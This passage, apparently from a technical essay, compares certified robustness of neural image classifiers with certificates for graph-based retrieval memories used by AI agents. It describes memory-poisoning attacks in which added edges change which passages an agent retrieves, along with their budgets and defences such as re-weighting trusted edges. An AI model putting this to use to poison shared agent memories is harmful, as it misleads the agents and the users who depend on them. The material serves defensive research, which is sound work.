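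The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are hard to compare. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 2/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 therefore contains images outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255.

Certified accuracy has risen steadily. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a 2021 network based on the Cayley transform reached 61.4%, and BRONet reached 70.6% in 2025. LipNeXt reaches 73.2% under the same conditions, without artificially generated training images. On ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network to 22.4%.

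How a network is trained largely determines how much robustness can be proved. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two approaches. Adversarial training reduces the loss on attacks found during training, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training reduces an upper bound instead, and the best recent methods combine the two.

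De Palma compared the approaches at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and found that two networks with similar accuracy under attack had very different certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network correctly labelled 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of a 500-image sample. A second network, trained partly to imitate the first and partly to have good interval bounds, correctly labelled 70.7% of images under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 64.4% on the sample.

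### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests verifiers on shared problems, using hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect result loses 150. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won the main track with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, a tool "vibe-coded" by instructing an AI model, scored 2,279, and PyRAT scored 1,814. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

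In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Speed is still a problem. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks, each limited to 1,000 seconds, on six networks trained to be certifiable. About 5% of the checks ran out of time, and those alone took nearly 35 days of computing. Better relaxations may help. For ℓ2 changes, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a relaxation that, without branching, outperforms strong branch-and-bound verifiers on its benchmarks.

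Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check. Such a check is already easy for a random walk with local budgets, because an auditor can solve for the expected rewards on the claimed worst graph and confirm that no allowed edge change improves the attack at any node.

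### The two guarantees point by point

| | Neural classifier | Random-walk retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | One input, within a norm ball | The edges of a stored graph, within a budget or share cap |
| Protected output | One label | A set of k items, or one item's place in it |
| Source of the margin | Training | The stored data, the query and the damping factor |
| Tightness | Exact with enough time; fast bounds are often loose unless training allowed for them | Exact for one lead under local budgets on one-way edges; otherwise usually a bound |
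| Cost | One run of the network for a Lipschitz bound; minutes or more for branch and bound | One PageRank calculation for the bound on total movement; seconds per pair of items for policy iteration |
| Exact or probabilistic | Deterministic, except for randomized smoothing | Deterministic, except for votes over random deletions |
| When new data arrive | Holds until someone changes the network | Holds only while all changes to the graph fit the threat model |

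Classifier research can measure how tight certificates are across a whole test set by comparing two accuracies. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. For De Palma's method on CIFAR-10, these limits are 70.6% and 64.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 36.4% and 35.1% at 8/255. At the larger radius, a perfect verifier could therefore certify at most another 1.3% of the test images.

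The same method would work for retrieval, where existing results already give an upper limit. Fei and colleagues changed the selection for 32–50% of questions by adding six light edges, so no sound certificate against that attacker could cover more than 50–68% of those questions. Nobody seems to have published the matching lower limit. Certified recall, the share of needed passages that provably stay in the top five, would also be more informative than the share of stable selections. For HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue, it could not exceed the ordinary recall of 74.7%.

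A certificate for an image depends only on the image and the network, so it stays valid however many other images are classified. In a memory, every write changes the graph. An existing certificate still holds if all the writes since it was issued, taken together, fit the threat model, so legitimate writes count toward the same budget as malicious ones. With a budget of 600 units of edge weight, 500 units of legitimate additions leave a guarantee against only 100 more.

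Another difference is that a new passage, unlike invisible noise in an image, can contain a fact that should change what an agent retrieves. A certificate that covers all new passages would prove that the agent cannot retrieve the useful ones either. This is why the threat model for the shared memory protected only the order of passages from trusted agents.

### A known constant, but shared edges

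One step of the PageRank calculation shrinks the ℓ1 distance between any two sets of scores to at most c times its previous size, whatever the graph. This property, called contraction, has to be designed into neural networks. Because PageRank always has it, an operator knows the multiplier c/(1 − c) in the earlier bounds without analysing the graph, whereas a verifier has to examine a neural network's weights layer by layer.

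The walk has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ1 norm for changes to the restart vector. Hu and colleagues needed a special architecture and training procedure to get a constant of 1 for images.

But the restart vector corresponds to a classifier's input, and the edges correspond to its weights, because the same edges serve every question. An attacker has to prepare each changed image separately, and it affects only one prediction, whereas a changed edge at a popular entity can affect every question whose walk passes through it, including future ones. Editing a memory's edges is therefore closer to tampering with a network's weights, which norm-ball certificates don't cover, than to adding noise to an image.

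Deterministic certificates still hold when many questions share one graph. Each certificate covers every graph in the threat model, so if 1,000 questions have certificates, no allowed attack can change the certified result for any of them. One attack may also break fewer of the remaining questions than their number suggests, because an attacker who can change six edges has to use the same six against all of them, while certification considers a separate worst case for each question.

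The other structural difference is the number of close rivals. A CIFAR-10 label has nine rivals and an ImageNet label has 999, and training raises the correct label's score relative to theirs. A top-five selection from the MuSiQue passages depends on 58,255 leads of a selected passage over an unselected one, and HippoRAG 2 is not designed to make these leads large. If two passages report the same fact and connect to the same entities, they will have similar scores however good the retriever is.

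### Could a retriever have wider margins?

Training could help in principle. Lipschitz-bounded classifiers often use a loss that penalizes margins too small for the target radius. A retriever could learn a weight for each type of edge from questions with known supporting passages, and the loss could penalize every supporting passage that leads the best excluded one by less than β. Bojchevski and Günnemann's robust training raised the share of certified nodes in a similar way, though their classifier could also learn new scores from each node's text.

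The gains would have a hard limit. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't improve a classifier's certificate, because it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten. A random walk's scores can't all be scaled up in any case, since they must sum to 1. No training could give the fifth passage a lead above 0.4, which is the shared memory's bound on total movement. Different questions also compete for the same edges, since making one edge at an entity heavier draws walkers away from the entity's other edges.

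Lowering c improves the certificate more than it improves the ranking's actual robustness. In the four-node graph, the total-movement bound certifies the pair {A, B} against a new S–C edge of weight up to 0.20 when c is 0.5, and up to 0.40 when c is 0.2. But solving the equations for a general c shows that C ties with B at weight 1 whatever the damping, so lowering c doesn't make the attack any harder.

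Re-weighting edges by their source makes the attack harder. Suppose the store multiplies every trusted edge's weight by ten. If the clean graph contains only trusted edges, its scores don't change, because the walk depends only on ratios of weights. An attacker's edge now diverts far fewer walkers, and C's score reaches B's only when that edge has weight 10. The total-movement bound certifies the pair up to weight 2.0 instead of 0.20. This has the same effect as dividing the weights of an untrusted writer's edges by ten, so it depends on reliable records of who wrote each edge and a limit on the weight of untrusted edges. It also reduces the influence of that writer's honest contributions.

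An operator could also let the number of retrieved passages vary and cut the list at the widest gap between scores. Suppose the best six scores are 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.04, 0.038 and 0.036. With a fixed top five, the gap at the cutoff is 0.002, so the ordinal criterion needs a β below 0.002. If the system may return three, four or five passages, it cuts after the third, where the gap is 0.06. The certificate must then guarantee that an attacker can neither change the set nor make another gap the widest. A movement of β can reduce the lead of one gap over another by at most 1.5β, so the guarantee holds if the widest gap exceeds each of the others by more than 1.5β, which is true here for any β below 0.038. The drawback is that the agent reads two fewer passages and might have needed one of them.

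There seems to be no published test of any of these changes on a graph memory. Cutting at the widest gap is probably the easiest to try, since it needs no training data and no record of who wrote what.

### Objections to both kinds of guarantee

Critics of certified robustness often say that real attackers aren't limited to the changes in the threat model. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign or photograph it from an unusual angle, and neither change fits in a small norm ball. One reply is that a classifier that fails within the ball is unreliable anyway. Another is to certify more realistic changes. The competition now includes camera movements and rewordings of sentences, but the examples are still modest. In one benchmark, a typical radius is a camera shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. For sentences, the verifier checks a box around the embeddings of generated rewordings, and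 an attacker's wording may fall outside that box.

This objection is stronger against classifiers because the owner of an image service cannot make strangers keep their changes below 2/255, whereas a memory store can reject an edge that exceeds a writer's budget. The store loses that advantage if it accepts free text without checking the edges the text creates.

Certified systems also tend to be less accurate. At the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, De Palma's certifiable network labels 55.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the adversarially trained one. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt labels 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Larger networks and more training images have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, but progress may slow. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds only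 about 5% to certified accuracy.

Certification reduces retrieval accuracy only if the operator changes the retriever. Certifying an existing ranking leaves every score unchanged, so the agent's answers are no worse. The weakness is instead that few questions are certified. Lowering c or switching to voting over groups of edges does reduce accuracy, and the loss could be severe for multi-step questions.

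The third objection is that certifying one component does not certify the whole system. Even the component's own certificate can fail when the network runs on a computer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. They arise because the program computes in exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounding. Someone who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. A random walk is less vulnerable to rounding, since each step shrinks earlier errors by a factor of c.

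The usual reply is to include more of the system in the proof. One competition benchmark combines a controller, the physical system it steers and a safety condition into a single network, and requires a proof that covers all the system's possible states in a bounded region. A retrieval certificate leaves out more of the system, because a top-five set is only an intermediate result, whereas a classifier's label is often the output that people use. The certificate does not cover the language model that extracts the triples, the matching that chooses the seeds or the model that writes the answer.

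The answering model is the hardest part to include. Language models rely on attention layers, which in their standard form have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by other parts of itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind these models) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. For now, guarantees about answers depend on defences such as RobustRAG, which processes each passage separately and so loses the multi-step reasoning that people build graph memories for.
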